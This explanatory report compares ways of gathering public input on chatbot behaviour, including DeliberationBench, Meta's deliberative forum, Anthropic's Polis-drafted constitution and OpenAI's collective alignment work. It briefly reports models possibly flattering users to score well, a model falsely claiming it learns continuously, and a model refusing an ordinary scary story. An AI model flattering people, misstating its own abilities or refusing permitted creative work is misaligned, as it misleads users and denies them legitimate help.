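The published data have had one use unrelated to Meta's products. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench, a test of how language models influence people's opinions, partly from the forum's American results, and ran their experiment with AI chats to try it out. People disagree about which way a chatbot should move someone's view on, say, taxes, so Hewitt and colleagues base their standard for good influence on the process by which opinions change. They argue that a deliberative poll changes minds in a way that people of different politics can accept as fair, because participants hear opposing arguments and balanced experts. If conversations with a model shift opinions in the same direction as the poll did, that is some reason to think the model's influence is benign.

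The benchmark covers 65 proposals on 12 topics, six of which come from Meta's forum. The rest come from three American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2022 on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and democratic reform. The researchers randomly assigned topics and models to participants. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's own Llama 4 Scout.

Of the participants who discussed the policy topic rather than travel, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views on the forum's proposals. Individual ratings moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting moves in either direction. The average shifts after these chats matched those at the forum closely enough that, if the two were unrelated, chance would produce a match at least as close about one time in 100. The six models had very similar effects, though participants found some much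 more accurate and enjoyable than others.

The main weakness is that a model could mislead or flatter people and still score well by reproducing a deliberative poll's average shift. There is some reason for concern, because the standard deviation of ratings on the forum's proposals rose by 0.10 after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this, and the rise did not differ significantly from the travel group's.

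The forum is also a noisy benchmark, because few of its effects on American participants were distinguishable from chance. Noise tends to hide an association, so it doesn't explain the overall result, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to whether a model's influence on any single proposal is good or bad. A model might also move opinion away from the poll's result because it supplied better information. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the benchmark, but to examine large differences from it one by one. They would be most concerned about differences that benefit the model's developer, which are a real possibility here because half of the topics are about how chatbots should behave.

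## How does it compare with drafting a constitution on Polis?

On 17 October 2023, eleven days before Meta's forum began, Anthropic announced that it had trained a language model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had drafted online. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to bring public input into decisions about technology. The two organisations used Polis, a tool that lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team turned the votes into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model.

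### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic already had a constitution for Claude, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to see what the public would write instead. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race.

The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had also discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But discussing AI with friends takes much more interest than having heard of one chatbot, so the participants were Americans who already followed the subject.

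The project then went through these steps:

1. The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. In pilots without seeds, confused participants had often proposed things that were out of scope.
2. Participants saw one statement at a time and chose to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)
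3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that training on a constitution could not achieve, and rewrote some badly phrased statements. This left 275.
4. They ranked the 275 by how much support each had across groups of like-minded voters, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged statements that made the same point and reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.
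6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of possible responses, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from those choices.

### How Polis scores agreement

The ranking in the fourth step uses a measure called group-aware consensus, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, designed to protect minorities from being outvoted. Polis first places every participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike sit close together. It then divides them into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper does not explain.)

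For each statement, Polis estimates the level of agreement within each group and multiplies the estimates together:

agreement within a group = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

score = agreement in group A × agreement in group B × …

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keep it from reaching 0 or 100 percent after only a few votes. "Pass" votes count in the total, so they lower a statement's estimate just as "disagree" votes do.

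If 80 of 100 voters in one group and 30 of 50 in another agree with a statement, overall agreement is 110 of 150, or 73 percent. The estimated agreement rates for the two groups are 81/102 = 0.794 and 31/52 = 0.596, and the score is their product, 0.47. If both groups had agreed at a rate of 73 percent, the score would have been about 0.53, so uneven support lowers the score.

The cut-off for Anthropic's constitution was 0.723. Since neither group's estimate can exceed 1, every statement that passed must have had an estimated agreement of at least 72 percent in both groups. The smaller group could therefore block any statement it disliked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates that group's power when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". A minority that does not vote distinctively enough to form its own group does not have this power.

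The number of groups also depends partly on the software. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, each time starting from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where a comparison was possible. Neither grouping is necessarily right, but the choice between them can change which statements count as consensus.

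### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues found roughly 50 percent overlap in concepts between the two constitutions. The public one put more weight on objectivity and presenting all sides of an issue. It also covered making responses accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically address. More than half of the public constitution's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

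The two models performed about as well as Claude Instant 1.2, a Claude model from 2023. Current systems are far more capable, so the scores are now useful only for comparing the effects of the two constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
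| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

For the two ratings, people chatted with two models at once and picked the response they preferred. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players, with Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero. The gap of 22 points in harmlessness means that people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100, and it is only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels this measure "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

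The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. This is good evidence that the content of a constitution matters, but weaker evidence for public involvement itself, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles.

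On another test, the public model's answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model's, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

Some principles had effects that voters may not have wanted. One favoured the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Another favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the other model correctly answered that it did not learn from experience. Participants had voted without seeing how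 any principle would change a chatbot's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future.

These exchanges are only illustrations, since the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) said that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

### How much did the researchers shape it?

Huang and colleagues are open about the many decisions they made, and they published their data. Their published lists suggest that the seed statements influenced the result more than they think. They doubt the seeds made much difference, because there were 275 statements in the end and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seeds. But at least nine of the 21 seeds are in the final constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from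 Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers supplied part of the overlap between the two documents. Participants voted for these statements, but might not have thought of them on their own.

The order in which statements were shown may also matter. The average participant voted on about one in seven of the final 275 statements, and Polis's standard software at the time gave priority to those that had already won agreement. According to Gelauff's reading of the code, a statement that all of its first ten voters agreed with was 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that all ten rejected, other things being equal. If Anthropic's modified version kept this rule, a statement that drew early disagreement would have had few chances to win support later.

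Selecting for consensus also leaves out the questions on which people most need a decision. Two of the seed statements took opposite sides on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Neither gained enough support across the groups, so the constitution does not address the question. The model also has to balance conflicting accepted principles by itself, such as one to go along with questions "without filter" and another to avoid helping with unlawful acts.

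Huang and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that Americans broadly agree about how chatbots should behave. But more than 80 percent of the statements in Gelauff's collection drew more agreement than disagreement, regardless of subject. People can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind much more easily than they can agree on what it should do when the two conflict.

### The two methods side by side

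| | Meta's forum | Anthropic's Polis project |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the statements | The organisers | Participants, with 21 seeds from the researchers |
| What participants learned | Briefing materials, opposing arguments, expert panels | Short instructions and answers to common questions |
| Discussion | Small groups over two days | None |
| Sample | 1,545 people in four countries, from opt-in panels | 1,002 Americans who already followed AI |
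| Control group | 1,108 people | None |
| Result | Ratings of proposals before and after discussion | 75 principles |
| Route to a model | Advice that Meta was free to ignore | Direct use in training an experimental model |

Both projects dealt with how humanlike a chatbot should be. One of the seed statements on Polis was that the AI "shouldn't act like it has an identity like a human's". It is missing from the final constitution, so it presumably fell below the cut-off. The final constitution does include an instruction, which the researchers combined from three similar statements, to choose the response that most clearly identifies itself as coming from an AI and does not deceive. Anthropic's constitution was much stricter, with instructions not to imply having a body, feelings or a life history, and to prefer the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user".

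At Meta's forum, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that are as humanlike as possible, but only if the user is informed. The results of both projects therefore support the principle that chatbots shouldn't deceive people about what they are.

The forum's proposal would have failed Anthropic's cut-off even in Brazil, where support was highest at 63 percent. If 63 percent of all voters agree, support in at least one group must be 63 percent or lower, which is too low however the software divides the voters. The comparison is rough because the forum used a scale from 0 to 10, but it shows how the Polis method would have discarded a finding that the forum could report as a modest majority.

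The main argument for the forum is that participants heard opposing arguments before giving their final answers, and that the researchers could estimate how much the event changed their minds. Nobody knows how many of the 75 principles drafted on Polis participants would still have supported after hearing a good counterargument. Polis also requires much less of participants. In Gelauff's data, a typical first session lasts about four minutes.

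Polis arguably had a more open agenda, even after the researchers' editing. Its participants raised accessibility for disabled people and asked that the model not be "easily led astray" by users who pretend the rules don't apply. Participants in Meta's forum could discuss only the proposals they were given. The constitution was also used directly in training, so the researchers could compare the resulting model with another one. Advice to a product team doesn't allow that comparison. However, Anthropic decided what to do after the experiment, and the paper contains no commitment about released versions of Claude.

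The methods can be combined. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate in future projects. Austria did something similar in 2022, when a national climate assembly met over six weekends and drew on five Polis conversations involving more than 5,000 people.

### What companies have done since

More companies have joined Stanford's deliberative polls. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Like Meta, Microsoft and Cohere develop their own language models. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner on the Polis project, announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined too, and it helped vet the briefing materials.

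Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from data such as location. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the event could be a "blueprint" for the industry, but lists no product decision that followed from it. The Stanford lab planned another industry forum for 2026 with more companies. Meta has also continued to hold forums on its own, including one on AI wearables with 319 Americans and a control group (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

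OpenAI has developed a different method to get public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company later published *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. This avoids one weakness of the Polis project, because people judged actual behaviour, not just abstract principles. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants did not discuss them with each other.

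OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may somewhat overstate how well the document matches people's preferences, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules.

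Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest, but did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Its process is more closely tied to a company's rulebook than Meta's forum was, but both companies have the final say.

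Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and some outside experts, but not from Claude's users. Anthropic has shown that it can reach them. Landemore notes that in one week of 2025, the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to get from it.

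### Assemblies outside the companies

Some critics want public input that does not depend on a company's goodwill. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that civil society should build the alternative, not the AI industry or the universities it increasingly funds. It holds that only an independent founder can write rules that bind powerful companies. The objection applies to the forums too, since Meta paid for the 2023 forum and Stanford ran it.

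In her August 2026 essay, Landemore writes that the ideal would be a worldwide, in-person process leading to an independent global citizens' assembly, but that there may not be time. Only the big AI platforms can put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week, so she proposes that they consult their users now and that AI models turn the answers into an interim global constitution for AI within months.

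People would then test and revise that draft in online discussions, as they did at Meta's forums but on a far larger scale. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. Governments would provide money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results, and the United Nations would convene the last stage. No court would enforce the constitution, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

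She acknowledges that the early stages would have limited legitimacy, because users of AI platforms don't represent humanity and the models that summarise their views aren't neutral. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The later assemblies are supposed to correct for this, but they would start from a draft written by the companies' own models, and on Polis many of the organisers' opening statements lasted to the end.
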